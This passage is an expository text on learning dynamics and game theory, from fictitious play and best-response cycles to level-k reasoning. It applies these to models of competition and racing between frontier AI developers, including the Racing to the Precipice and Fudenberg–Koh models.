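The reason is easiest to see if each round is very short. Let D be the best average payoff a developer could get against its rival's record so far, and R the best the rival could get against the developer's record. In a zero-sum game, D + R is never negative, and it is zero only when the two records form an equilibrium. Each round adds the rival's latest move to its record, which moves D towards the payoff the developer just received, and R likewise moves towards the rival's latest payoff. Those two payoffs add up to zero, so every round moves D + R towards zero. With longer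 rounds, a player's best option can change abruptly from one round to the next, and Robinson's proof accounts for this.

Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that the rule can fail in other games. In a version of his example, a leader and a follower each pick coding, biology or robotics as a research field. The follower gains 1 if it picks the leader's field. The leader gains 1 if its field comes right after the follower's in the order coding, biology, robotics and back to coding. Otherwise, each gains nothing. In the only equilibrium, both choose each field a third of the time.

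If both start in coding and use fictitious play, the leader moves to biology, the follower goes after it, the leader moves to robotics, and so on. The successive combinations last 1, 2, 4, 7, 12, 19, 29, 44 and 66 rounds. Each lasts about 50% longer than the one before, which is enough to keep shifting the overall frequencies of the companies' choices, so these never settle. The argument for zero-sum games breaks down because the two payoffs add up to 1 in every round of the chase, compared with an average of 2/3 in equilibrium. Both companies earn more from the chase than they would at the equilibrium, so neither has much reason to want it to end.

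### Limits on every learning rule

Fictitious play is a crude rule, but a large class of learning rules, including cleverer ones, also fails in some games. Hart and Mas-Colell (2002), in *Uncoupled dynamics cannot lead to Nash equilibrium*, call a learning process *uncoupled* if the way each player adjusts does not depend on the other players' payoffs. They proved that no uncoupled process leads to Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games that have only one equilibrium.

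The inspection game gives an idea of why. An uncoupled rule ignores the rival's payoffs, and for some of those payoffs, any situation where the monitor cannot do better against the rival's present behaviour is an equilibrium. The rule must therefore leave the monitor where it is in every such situation. While the rival cheats in exactly 10 per cent of months, every checking frequency serves the monitor equally well, so if the monitor's frequency drifts from 40 to 45 per cent, its rule does not move it back. The rival reacts first, by cheating less, and so leaves its own equilibrium frequency.

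AI developers are close to this position. They can see what their rivals release, but not how much those rivals fear a disaster or how long their money will last. Credible disclosure of aims could help, since the theorem does not apply to rules that use rivals' payoffs. Randomness could also help. Hart and Mas-Colell show in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* that players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can find a *pure equilibrium*, one in which nobody randomises, wherever one exists, though the inspection game has none.

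Milionis and colleagues go further and allow rules that use everyone's payoffs. They consider any rule that maps the players' current mixed strategies to their next ones continuously, without randomness or memory, and give a game in which every such rule fails to reach equilibrium from some starting points. The game is a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed ring. A rule that worked from every starting point would have to shrink the whole solid space of strategies onto that ring, which is impossible, just as a rubber sheet can't be pulled onto its own rim without tearing.

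A game has a ring of equilibria only by numerical coincidence. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that the proof by Milionis and colleagues needs both this coincidence and a demanding definition of convergence. If either is missing, a trivial rule works, in which players choose one equilibrium and head straight for it. Biggar and colleagues object to that rule because nobody knows a fast way to find an equilibrium in large games, and they conjecture that every rule that always converges is intractable in the same way. Milionis and colleagues also show, without relying on the coincidence, that for a whole range of games near their example, no rule of their class converges even to *approximate* equilibria, in which nobody could gain more than a small amount by switching. With payoffs between 0 and 1, that amount can be as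 large as about 0.09.

Computation is a minor obstacle when each rival has only a few options. The inspection game, for example, takes a few lines of algebra to solve. Hart and Mas-Colell's result is more troubling for AI developers, because they can move directly to an equilibrium only if they know everyone's payoffs and agree on which equilibrium to play.

### Loops in games drawn at random

An impossibility theorem can be proved with a single game in which responses fail to settle, so it doesn't show how common such games are. To find out, researchers draw payoffs at random, hold them fixed, and follow the best responses to see whether they settle or cycle.

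Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2018), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, measured how common best-response cycles are in games where two players take turns. They varied the number of options and the correlation between the two players' payoffs, which is negative when what is good for one tends to be bad for the other. With 10 options each and a correlation of −0.7, 97.3 per cent of games contain at least one cycle. With 30 options each and unrelated payoffs, 84 per cent contain at least one cycle, and 36 per cent have no pure equilibrium. Nearly half have both a cycle and a pure equilibrium, so the outcome in those games depends on where play starts.

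They then tested whether these loops matter for players who learn in less mechanical ways. They simulated six learning rules, including fictitious play and a form of level-k learning, in 1,000 random games with 20 options each. The relative size of a game's loops and pure equilibria accounted for more than three quarters of the variation in how often each rule failed to settle. Players using the level-k rule predicted each other's next adjustment and responded to it in advance, but they still sometimes failed to settle.

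When play failed to settle, it was typically chaotic and did not usually follow the loop itself, so an observer of such a rivalry might see no pattern in it. Some players escaped a loop by taking the slightly worse of two nearly equal options, because they had a long memory or imperfect judgement.

Most players may still reach an equilibrium in a game that contains a loop. In *Best-Response Dynamics, Playing Sequences, and Convergence to Equilibrium in Random Games*, Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2022) calculated the chance that two players with unrelated payoffs reach one from a random start. When each player has a large number m of options, this chance is about √(π/m). Their exact formula gives 88 per cent for two options, 48 per cent for ten and about 17 per cent for a hundred. The inspection game is in the remaining eighth of two-option games, where responses cycle. With a hundred options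 each, half of all sequences have either settled or begun to repeat within about 17 moves.

With three or more players, whether play settles depends heavily on the order of moves. Heinrich and colleagues prove that if players move in a fixed rotation, the chance of reaching a pure equilibrium falls to zero as the game grows. If the next player is chosen at random, play almost always reaches a pure equilibrium when one exists, as it does in about 63 per cent of large games. An earlier paper proved the random-order result for many players with two options each, and Heinrich and colleagues rely on simulations for other cases.

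In their example with three players and two options each, a fixed rotation keeps two of the players cycling through the same four situations. The third player could break the loop by moving in one of these situations, but its turn never comes at that point. With random turns it eventually does, and play settles. In further simulations, adding random turns to a fixed rotation made convergence more frequent but slower.

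Frontier developers change their plans at irregular times, when a model is ready or a rival surprises them, so their timing is closer to random turns than to a fixed rotation. An agreement to revise plans in strict rotation would be more orderly, but it could prolong a cycle that irregular timing would have broken.

*Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023), however, proves that when there are many players with few options each, a simple process of best responses with some inertia reaches a pure equilibrium in all but a tiny fraction of the games that have one. These conditions might fit dozens of companies and governments that each decide only whether to support a pause, but not four or five laboratories with many choices each.

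### When rivals share some of their payoffs

The correlation between payoffs matters more than the number of options. Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, counted loops for several types of two-player game. The table applies their formulas to games in which each player has 10 options.

| Type of game | Average number of pure equilibria | Average number of longer loops |
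|---|---|---|
| Unrelated payoffs | 1 | 0.66 |
| Symmetric (same payoffs with the roles swapped) | 1.9 | 0.62 |
| Zero-sum | 0.0001 | At least 1 in almost every game |
| Common interest (identical payoffs) | 5.3 | 0 |

If a game has no equilibrium, best responses must end in a loop, so the zero-sum entry for loops follows from the entry beside it. Common-interest games have no loops because they are potential games.

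AI developers' aims partly align and partly conflict. Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini (2022) study random games with partly aligned payoffs in *Best-Response dynamics in two-person random games with correlated payoffs*. For each combination of actions, the two players have the same payoff with probability p and unrelated payoffs otherwise. As the number of actions grows, the chance that best responses reach a pure equilibrium falls to zero if p is zero, but rises to one if p has any fixed value above zero.

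Play settles if one player's move leaves the other with nothing better to move to before the sequence returns to an earlier move and cycles. Each player picks the best of many options, so its payoff there is very high. With probability p the other player's payoff is equally high, and then there is roughly an even chance that the other player has no better move. Each move therefore settles play with a probability of at least about p/2, however many options there are, while the chance of returning to an earlier move shrinks as options multiply. With 100 options each and the same payoff for both players in one outcome in ten, a rough calculation gives a chance of settling near 60 per cent, compared with 17 per cent when no payoffs are shared.

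This is the most hopeful result for rivals who compete for customers but all fear a disaster. A catastrophe that harmed everyone would be a shared payoff, so by this reasoning the developers' responses could settle even if they agreed about little else. However, Mimun and colleagues scatter the shared payoffs evenly over all outcomes, whereas a fear of disaster applies mainly to the worst ones. If a developer thinks its own choices hardly change the chance of disaster, the fear is the same under every option and does not affect which one is best.

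In a small game, the amount of shared fear of disaster also matters. Suppose the rival in the inspection game suffers a fraction f of the 10 units of harm from undetected training, so that it gains only 4 − 10f from undetected cheating. With f = 0.2, the responses still cycle. The monitor needs to check in only 25 per cent of months instead of 40, which saves it some money, but the rival still cheats in 10 per cent of months, as it did under harsher penalties. Once f exceeds 0.4, the rival loses by cheating even if it is undetected, so it complies, the monitor stops checking, and the responses settle.

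Settling does not guarantee a good outcome either. Common-interest games with 10 options have more than five pure equilibria on average, and a sequence of best responses stops at the first one it reaches. Two developers who both fear a disaster could still settle into a race if neither could make itself safer by slowing down alone.

### Real rivalries and random draws

The rivalry between AI developers is not a randomly generated game, so results about random games may not apply to it. Pangallo and colleagues discuss this objection. They compare their approach with that of the ecologist Robert May, who found that large ecosystems with random interactions tend to be unstable. Many real ecosystems have lasted a long time, so they must differ from random ones in some way, and ecologists are still working out how. Likewise, if real rivalries rarely cycle, they must differ from random games in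 some way that explains it.

One plausible explanation is that real options have an order. In a random game, the payoff from using 10 per cent more computing power is unrelated to the payoff from using 5 per cent more, whereas actual payoffs mostly change gradually between neighbouring options. If each of two developers also wants to race harder when the other does, Milgrom and Roberts's conditions hold and the loops disappear, however many levels of effort there are. Ordered options and gradual payoffs are not enough on their own, since the linear case whose sign flips for ever has both.

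Other parts of the rivalry, such as inspection, espionage and evasion, are more likely to cycle than a randomly drawn game, because one side wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to avoid a match. Two developers might therefore settle on how much computing power to use but keep changing their choices about what to hide and when to look.

The random-game results are most useful as a starting assumption when nobody knows the game's structure, but even then the share of games that settle depends on how many options the analyst counts. If two developers with unrelated payoffs can only race or pace, about seven games in eight settle. If each developer also chooses what to train, what to publish and which customers to supply, it may have a hundred combinations to choose from, and about five games in six don't settle.

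## What changes when the reasoning stops after a few steps

Actors usually think through only a few steps of a chain of rivals' responses, especially when they face a deadline such as setting this month's budget. Stopping early does little harm if each response is weaker than the one before. If the responses grow, or if a slight change of belief can make an actor switch options, the outcome can depend on steps the actors didn't consider.

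### When distant beliefs hardly matter

Each step of reasoning about a rival draws on a further *order* of belief. A developer's first-order belief is about the world, such as how much a new model will earn. Its second-order belief is about what the rival believes the model will earn, its third-order belief is about what the rival thinks the developer believes, and so on. Weinstein and Yildiz (2006), in *Impact of Higher-Order Uncertainty*, asked how much an actor's choice can change if its first k orders of belief stay fixed and all the later ones vary.

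Their simplest examples are linear. Suppose two developers each set their pace equal to their estimate of the new model's earnings plus b times the pace they expect of the other. Replacing the rival's pace with the rule that produces it, over and over, gives

pace = own estimate + b × (estimate of the rival's estimate) + b² × (estimate of the rival's estimate of the developer's estimate) + ...

If the response slope b is 0.5 and all the estimates agree, the first three terms make up 87.5 per cent of the total. If b is −0.5, the running totals alternate above and below the final total as they approach it, in the same proportions as those of two developers in Cournot's market. In both cases, stopping at any point gives the right sign, and stopping after three or four terms gives roughly the right size.

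The general result doesn't require best responses to be linear. Suppose that when an actor's expectations of its rivals change, its best response changes by at most b times as much, where b is less than one. Then all its beliefs above order k together can change its equilibrium action by at most bᵏ times the full range of that action. This is because a change in a developer's beliefs from order k upwards is a change in what it thinks its rival believes from order k − 1 upwards. If that changes the action it expects from the rival by some amount, its own best response changes by at most b times that amount. Each further order shrinks the effect by the same factor.

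An analyst who wants to predict a developer's pace to within 5 per cent of its range therefore needs five orders of belief if the slope is 0.5 and twenty-nine if it is 0.9. Weinstein and Yildiz warn that the required number may be too high to be useful in practice. A conclusion reached after a few steps is safe if an error as large as the bound allows would not change it.

With several rivals, the slopes add together, as in Palander's condition. If the combined slope b exceeds one, the weights in the series grow. At b = 1.5 they are 1, 1.5, 2.25 and so on, so the developer's guesses about its rivals' guesses count for more than its own view of the facts.

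### When distant beliefs decide the outcome

Racing and pausing are all-or-nothing choices, so near the threshold a slightly different belief about the rival switches the action from one to the other, and the bound no longer applies. *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2007) showed how much can then depend on beliefs that no observer could check. Its theorem concerns *rationalizable* actions, which are those left after an analyst repeatedly eliminates every option that is not a best response to anything the others might still do.

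The economist Ariel Rubinstein's e-mail game of 1989 fits a joint pause well. Suppose two developers each gain 0.4 if both pause, a developer that pauses alone loses 0.6, and a developer that races gets 0. Pausing is best only if the chance that the other pauses is above 0.6. If both know these payoffs, know that both know them, and so on without end, then racing and pausing are both rationalizable.

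Now suppose there is an even chance that the danger is not real, in which case pausing loses money whatever the other developer does. Only the first developer knows whether the danger is real. If it is, the first developer's computers automatically send the second developer a message, the second's computers confirm it, the first's confirm the confirmation, and so on. Each message has an even chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does.

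A second developer that has received nothing thinks it twice as likely that there was no danger (a chance of 1/2) as that the first message was lost (1/4). It therefore expects the first developer to race with a probability of at least two thirds, so it races as well. A first developer that has sent one message and received no reply thinks its message is twice as likely to have been lost as the reply. It therefore expects the second developer to race with a probability of at least two thirds, and it races too, even though it knows the danger is real. The same argument applies after ten messages or a hundred.

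If the alternative to a real but ordinary danger is instead a danger so great that a developer does better to pause even when the other races, the same step-by-step reasoning leads both developers to pause, however many messages they have exchanged. In both versions, a developer that has exchanged fifty messages knows that the ordinary danger is real, knows that the other knows it, and so on for about fifty levels, yet it races in the first version and pauses in the second.

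The structure theorem extends this to games in general. Suppose a model has finitely many possible *types* (a type is one version of an actor, with its own aims and beliefs), and an actor in it has several rationalizable actions. However many orders of belief the analyst has pinned down, a tiny adjustment to those beliefs, combined with the right beliefs at higher orders, could make any one of those actions the only rationalizable one. One person might predict that developers will settle on a joint pause because all of them prefer it, and another might predict a race because racing is the safer bet. Neither prediction is robust to these changes in beliefs unless it already follows from eliminating bad options.

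The proof needs a *richness* assumption, that for each action the actors can't entirely rule out payoffs that would make it best whatever the others did. Penta (2012), in *Higher Order Uncertainty and Information*, says that the underlying assumption that actors have no information on payoffs is unnatural in many settings. Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, adds that the richness condition often makes the test of robustness needlessly demanding. Richness isn't far-fetched for AI developers, though, since it's easy to imagine one company that would race whatever its rivals did and another that would have to stop because it had run out of money.

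Weinstein and Yildiz (2011), in *Sensitivity of equilibrium behavior to higher-order beliefs in nice games*, drop that assumption and return to Cournot's market with many sellers, where simultaneous responses fail to settle. They show that one can never robustly rule out any output below the level a monopolist would choose.

A stronger objection is that the strange case in the e-mail game had a probability of one half at the outset. Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris require such cases to be improbable from the start, and Weinstein and Yildiz report that the result is then lopsided. With the payoffs above, a small initial doubt can still make racing the only outcome, but no equally small initial hope can make pausing the only outcome. Racing has the advantage because pausing alone loses more than a joint pause gains. If a joint pause gained more than pausing alone lost, pausing would have the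 advantage.

### Fear that feeds on itself

Thomas Schelling described the human version of this spread in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), in a chapter on the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. An armed householder goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot, and so on. Schelling asked whether such expectations could strengthen a temptation to strike first until it caused an attack, even if the temptation was too weak to cause one by itself.

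In *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004), Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström model two countries that decide at the same time whether to acquire new weapons, without knowing each other's type. Almost every type would most prefer that neither side arm, but would arm if it expected the other to. A few hostile types arm whatever they expect. The paper shows that, under certain conditions, both countries are certain to arm in the only equilibrium, however rare the hostile types are.

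Suppose the players are developers instead of countries, and racing costs each one between 0 and 9 units in money and danger, with every value equally likely. Each developer knows its own cost but not its rival's. A developer that races while its rival holds back gains 0.5 minus its cost, and one that holds back while its rival races loses 10. If both race, each bears only its own cost, and if both hold back, each gets 0. A developer that expects its rival to race with probability p therefore races if its cost is below 0.5 × (1 − p) + 10p.

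At the first step, only the developers with costs below 0.5 race, about 6 per cent of the total. Developers with slightly higher costs take this into account and race too, which raises the share racing to 11 per cent, and so on. The table compares this with a case in which a developer that holds back alone loses 8 units instead of 10.

| Steps of reasoning | Share that races if holding back alone loses 10 | Share that races if it loses 8 |
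|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 6% |
| 2 | 11% | 10% |
| 4 | 24% | 17% |
| 8 | 54% | 26% |
| 13 | 100% | 30% |
| No limit | 100% | 33% |

After two steps the columns are almost the same, but in the limit all developers race in one case and a third race in the other. The limits differ because the slope exceeds one only in the first case. Each extra percentage point of expected racing makes a further 1.06 per cent of developers race in the first case and 0.83 per cent in the second. Someone who reasons two steps ahead can't tell the cases apart from the result, but can by measuring the slope.

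Short-sightedness does some good here, because if every developer stopped after two steps, 89 per cent would hold back where perfect reasoners would all race. This restraint may not last, because developers can also go through the steps by watching each other. A company that sees 11 per cent of its rivals racing this year has a reason to race next year, even though it did not work this out in advance.

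Baliga and Sjöström also show that talk can stop fear from spreading, even though actors can say anything without penalty and nobody can verify it. Fear reaches the peaceable types only through the types in between, each of which races because slightly more hostile types do. In the equilibrium with talk, the moderately hostile types identify themselves, while the most hostile pose as peaceable. When two actors have both sent the peaceable message, each has to worry only that the other is one of the most hostile types. If those are rare enough, the peaceable types hold back, and the probability of an arms race falls close to zero. So a developer's public statement of intent could matter even if its most hostile rivals are sure to lie.

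### Verdicts that alternate, and how averaging damps them

In the last two games, a developer wanted to race if its rival did. In the next game, a developer wants to race only if its rival holds back, because two developers racing at once would be too dangerous. Suppose that racing is the best response if the chance that the rival races is below 0.4, that holding back is best if the chance is above 0.4, and that a level-0 developer races half the time.

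A level-1 developer sees a 0.5 chance that its rival races, so it holds back. A level-2 developer is sure that its rival holds back, so it races. A level-3 developer is sure that its rival races, so it holds back, and the choice keeps alternating at higher levels. Levin and Zhang (2022), in *Bridging Level-K to Nash Equilibrium*, find the same alternation in the game of chicken, where players at successive levels choose hawk, dove, hawk and so on.

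In a cognitive hierarchy, each developer considers rivals at all levels below its own. The usual assumption is that levels follow a Poisson distribution, with the share of developers at level k proportional to τᵏ/k!, where τ is the average level. The table uses τ = 1.5.

| Level | Share of population | Level-k: chance that rival races | Verdict | Cognitive hierarchy: chance that rival races | Verdict |
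|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.3% | – | Races half the time | – | Races half the time |
| 1 | 33.5% | 0.50 | Hold | 0.50 | Hold |
| 2 | 25.1% | 0 | Race | 0.20 | Race |
| 3 | 12.6% | 1 | Hold | 0.45 | Hold |
| 4 | 4.7% | 0 | Race | 0.39 | Race |
| 5 | 1.4% | 1 | Hold | 0.42 | Hold |
| 6 | 0.4% | 0 | Race | 0.41 | Hold |
| 7 | 0.1% | 1 | Hold | 0.41 | Hold |

A level-5 developer rescales the shares of levels 0 to 4 to sum to one, which gives weights of 0.227, 0.341, 0.256, 0.128 and 0.048. Half of level 0 and all of levels 2 and 4 race, for a total of 0.417. That is above 0.4, so the level-5 developer holds back, as does every higher level.

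The alternation dies out because each new level adds less to the average. A level 2 developer gives the level just below it a weight of 0.60. That weight falls to 0.31 for level 3, 0.13 for level 4 and 0.05 for level 5. In plain level-k reasoning the weight is always 1, so each developer responds only to the level just below. In the hierarchy, levels 5 and above together make up less than 2 per cent of the population. Even if all of them held back, the chance of racing would fall only to 0.41.

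The verdict has settled, but by a narrow margin. If the average level were 1.1 instead of 1.5, every level from 4 up would race, because each would put the chance that the rival races at 0.394 or less. Averaging therefore stops the verdict from reversing at each step, but which verdict it settles on depends on the average level, which nobody has measured for AI companies. The share of developers that race is less sensitive to that level. It is 41 per cent with an average level of 1.5 and 39 per cent with 1.1, close to the 40 per cent of the mixed equilibrium. An observer could therefore predict how much racing there will be more reliably than whether any one deep thinker will race.

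Levin and Zhang propose another remedy. They object that a level-k player never considers the game from its opponent's position, since it always assumes its opponent is less sophisticated. In their model, each player believes that its opponent is naïve with some probability and otherwise reasons exactly as it does. If each of the two developers thinks there is an even chance that the other is a level-0 type, they have a symmetric equilibrium in which each races 30 per cent of the time. Each then believes that the other will race with a probability of exactly 0.4, the average of 0.5 and 0.3, so neither has a reason to change. The model has no successive levels of reasoning, so its predictions do not alternate from one level to the next.

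### When finite and endless reasoning give opposite signs

After their financial crises, Japan and later the United States kept interest rates near zero for years, and inflation stayed low. Some economists, known as neo-Fisherians, concluded that low interest rates reduce inflation, and that a central bank that wants more inflation should raise rates. Standard models seem to support this. They have equilibria with *perfect foresight*, in which everyone correctly predicts the future. In these equilibria, if the bank fixes its rate forever, setting it one percentage point lower eventually makes inflation one point lower.

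García-Schmidt and Woodford (2019), in *Are Low Interest Rates Deflationary?*, argue that this conclusion assumes perfect foresight in a situation where people could not plausibly have it. In their account, people start with a forecast, work out what would happen if everyone acted on it, revise the forecast towards that result, and eventually stop. With any finite amount of this reflection, a promise to keep interest rates low for longer typically raises output and inflation in the near term.

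A one-line model, far simpler than theirs, shows how the sign can reverse. Measure everything in percentage points from its normal level, and let

inflation = 1.5 × expected inflation − 0.5 × interest rate

Suppose the bank permanently holds its rate one point below normal. If people start by expecting normal inflation, the first step of reasoning puts inflation 0.5 points above normal, and the next three steps put it 1.25, 2.4 and 4.1 points above. The only forecast that comes true is one point below normal, since 1.5 × (−1) + 0.5 = −1. The forecasts start above that point and move further away at every step. Someone who looks only at the equilibrium will therefore conclude that low rates reduce inflation, but stopping after any number of steps leads to the opposite conclusion.

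Now let the bank follow a Taylor rule, which makes it raise its rate by more than a point for each extra point of inflation. If it raises the rate by two points, starting from one point below normal, the model becomes

inflation = 0.75 × expected inflation + 0.25

The values after each step are 0.25, 0.44, 0.58 and so on, approaching an equilibrium of 1. They all have the same sign as the equilibrium, so the sign doesn't depend on when people stop. García-Schmidt and Woodford (2018) prove a matching result in their online appendix for a version of their model with constant expectations. Reflection converges if the bank responds more than one for one to inflation, and has an unstable direction if it responds less.

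With a fixed rate, the perfect-foresight equilibrium misleads for the same reason the equilibrium formula did in case (b) of the two-developer model. A draft of the article, García-Schmidt and Woodford (2015), sets a stricter standard than stability. It treats perfect foresight as a useful approximation only if reflection converges on it fairly quickly and from a wide range of initial beliefs. If people reason for only three steps, convergence after a hundred would not help someone forecast their behavior.

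García-Schmidt and Woodford accept a serious argument from their opponents, that a policy change far enough in the future should hardly matter today. On this argument, a promise to keep rates low for a very long time should work much like a promise to keep them low for ever. But they deny that perfect foresight describes what would happen under the permanent promise, so the comparison no longer leads to the neo-Fisherian conclusion. They also use the principle against the conventional way of choosing among perfect-foresight equilibria, in which the stimulus from a promise of low rates grows explosively as the promise gets longer. The effect is much smaller when people stop reasoning after a few steps.

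Stopping early makes the prediction less precise. In the one-line model, inflation is 0.5 after the first step and 4.1 after the fourth, so a forecaster who doesn't know how far people reason can be confident of the sign but not the size. A reliable sign would be valuable on its own for a question like whether a developer's slowdown raises or lowers total risk.

García-Schmidt and Woodford also average over levels, but not in the same way as a cognitive hierarchy. Average expectations in their process match those of a population of ordinary level-k thinkers whose levels follow a Poisson distribution with mean n. If each step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by a slope s, a level-k thinker's expectation is sᵏ times as far from equilibrium as the starting belief, and the population average is eⁿ⁽ˢ⁻¹⁾ times as far. With s = −1.2, expectations swing more widely at each higher level, but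 the average quickly approaches the equilibrium as n grows. With s = 1.2, the average moves away from it. Averaging therefore has the same effect as moving only halfway in each round, which settled case (c) but not case (b).

They think it is right to ignore the swings. To take them seriously, a person would have to believe that everyone else reasons to exactly level 9, then to exactly level 10, and make a very different forecast each time.

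### Where the reasoning starts

A different starting belief can reverse every level-k conclusion, so critics object that analysts can choose whichever belief gives the answer they want. Schipper and Zhou prove that for every rationalizable action, some starting belief would lead a level-1 player to choose it. An analyst who picks the starting belief (level 0) after seeing what people did can therefore explain any rationalizable action.

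One reply is to fix the starting belief in advance. Experimenters often assume that level 0 chooses every option with equal probability, reasoning that a person who knows nothing about another's behaviour has no reason to favour any option. Another is to treat level 0 purely as a level-1 player's belief, as Schipper and Zhou do, so evidence that real companies never choose at random doesn't refute the assumption.

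The starting belief has a provably limited effect. Whatever it is, a level-k action survives k rounds of eliminating bad options. If only one option survives two rounds, every starting belief leads to it by level 2. When response slopes are below one, the influence of the starting belief fades at the same rate as the influence of distant beliefs. With a slope of 0.5, an eighth of the starting belief's influence remains after three steps. The objection therefore matters most where responses are strong or where a small change in belief changes the action.

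Even there, averaging helps somewhat. In the cognitive hierarchy with a mean of 1.5, the share of developers that race is 39.8 per cent if level 0 races 20 per cent of the time, 40.2 per cent if it races 30 per cent, 41.0 per cent if it races 50 per cent and 45.2 per cent if it races 90 per cent. Every level from 5 up still switches, racing in the first case and holding back in the other three. But the choice makes little difference to them, because a developer whose belief is close to the threshold of 0.4 gains almost nothing from choosing correctly.

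A more practical reply is to base level 0 on what happened on an earlier occasion of the same kind, as García-Schmidt and Woodford allow for the initial forecast. For a small delay by one AI developer, the natural starting point is that rivals keep to their existing plans, which for most means racing. In the level-k example, this gives the same answer at every level as a level 0 that races half the time. A joint pause by all the leading developers has no precedent. Two analysts can then reason flawlessly, stop at the same level, and still give opposite advice because one assumes that companies keep their promises by default and the other assumes that they break them.

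## Game-theoretic models of the race between AI developers

Economists and philosophers have built formal models of the AI race. If one developer slows down on its own, its rivals also slow down, continue as before, or take the opportunity to pull ahead, depending on the model. In most of the models, one or two assumptions determine which response they choose.

### A race with a single move

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the probability that its AI avoids disaster equals the team's safety level.

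"Racing to the Precipice" finds, surprisingly, that information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. Suppose there are two teams, each equally likely to have any capability from 0 to 1, and each gains only by winning without a disaster. If neither team knows either capability, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If both capabilities are public, the weaker team is willing to drop all precautions, so the stronger team can set its safety level no higher than its lead if it wants to win. That lead averages one third, so the chance of disaster rises to 67 per cent. In this example, the risk is just as high if each team knows only its own capability.

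All the teams choose their safety levels at the same time and only once, so none can respond to another's slowdown. But suppose one of the two uninformed teams could publicly commit to a safety level of 0.6. The other's best response would be to partly match it, raising its own level from 0.5 to 0.56, because it would now win more often and so have more to lose from a disaster.

Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn add market structure to a static race of this kind in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026). According to Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), they find that an industry with a fixed pool of resources puts more of it into speed when the pool is divided among more firms. Firms in their model also decide only once, so a rival can't observe a slowdown and react to it.

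### When stopping is final

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other. Each firm's technology advances at a constant speed until the firm stops permanently. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While the leading firm is advancing, a disaster may end both firms' profits forever. Once both firms have stopped, the danger is over and their profits continue.

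The *hazard* is the rate at which disaster arrives, given that it has not happened yet. A firm that continues for another moment raises all its future profits by some percentage but also risks losing them all. The firm therefore gains from continuing as long as the percentage growth in profit exceeds the hazard.

In one of their examples, if we read the unit of time as a year, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.3 a year. Taking customers from the rival adds another 0.5 when the two firms are level, and less as the firm pulls ahead. The hazard starts at 0.2 a year and grows by about half every year.

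Fudenberg and Koh prove that in every equilibrium the leading firm stops between two dates:

- The earliest date is when a monopolist would stop, meaning a firm whose rival never left the starting line. In the example, this is after 1.91 years, when the cumulative chance of disaster is 44 per cent.
- The latest date is when a firm level with its rival would stop if it always believed that the rival was about to freeze. This belief makes the firm too optimistic about the profit from going further. In the example, it stops after 3.47 years, when the hazard reaches 0.8 and the cumulative chance of disaster is 78 per cent.

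The argument that nobody goes past the later date works backwards:

1. Suppose one firm has stopped and the other is still going at 3.47 years. The active firm's profit growth is at most 0.8 and would shrink as it pulled ahead, while the hazard is 0.8 and rising. It stops at once.
2. Suppose instead that both are still going. Each knows that if it stops, the other will see this and be in the position just described, so the other will stop too.
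3. Continuing wouldn't pay even if the rival stayed frozen, and it pays less if the rival keeps advancing. Stopping is therefore better, whatever the rival was planning.

A rival immediately matches a stop made at that date, but takes advantage of an earlier one by continuing. If a firm in the example stops after one year, its rival continues until 2.33 years and takes 79 per cent of the market. The firm that stopped first earns only about half of what it would earn if both stopped at 3.47 years, so it has no reason to stop that early.

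In this model, stopping early hurts the firm that does it, because its rival exploits this, but it also lowers the chance of disaster from 78 to 54 per cent. Once one firm has stopped, the other has fewer customers left to win, so it stops sooner than two firms racing side by side would.

These conclusions assume that stopping is permanent and ends the hazard. Fudenberg and Koh point out that if firms could restart, threats to resume could keep a race going past the latest date, or support earlier stops. They also consider a hazard that persists after everyone has stopped. Stopping then prevents only the increase in the hazard, so a firm compares its profit growth with that increase divided by the sum of the discount rate and the hazard. In the example, this ratio never exceeds 0.4, whereas two level firms each gain 0.8 by continuing, so there is no longer a latest date. This matters for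 AI because a model already in use may remain dangerous after its developer stops training new ones.

### Slow news and doubts about the rival

A firm that stops depends on its rival noticing, so Fudenberg and Koh model news of a stop as arriving after a random delay. In a second example, again taking the unit of time as a year, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.5 a year and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 0.25. The discount rate is 0.1 and the hazard rate is 1, which means a 63 per cent chance of disaster within a year.

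Each firm can expect 10 times its current annual profit if both stop now, but only 1.18 times if both race forever. A firm that stops without its rival ever finding out can expect 0.74 times. Racing forever is an equilibrium if the average delay before a rival finds out that a firm has stopped is longer than 15 years. If the delay is shorter, a firm does better to stop alone than to keep racing, and every equilibrium ends in a stop.

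Firms can tolerate such a long delay here because they are patient and the race is so deadly. With a discount rate of 0.5, they could tolerate an average delay of at most three years. Even when news arrives quickly, each firm would prefer the other to stop first, so both may keep racing for a while. Fudenberg and Koh show that this extra time shrinks towards zero as the news delay does.

Doubt about the rival is more damaging. Suppose each firm is either rational or of a type that never stops, and neither knows which type the other is. A rational firm could stop first and hope its rival follows, or the two could stop on an agreed date. The table applies the results to the second example, with an average delay of two years.

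| Chance that the rival is rational | What rational firms do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 8.7% | Always race for ever |
| 8.7% to 17.4% | Either stop at once or race for ever |
| Above 17.4% | Can stop at once, and the chance that two rational firms race for ever is limited |

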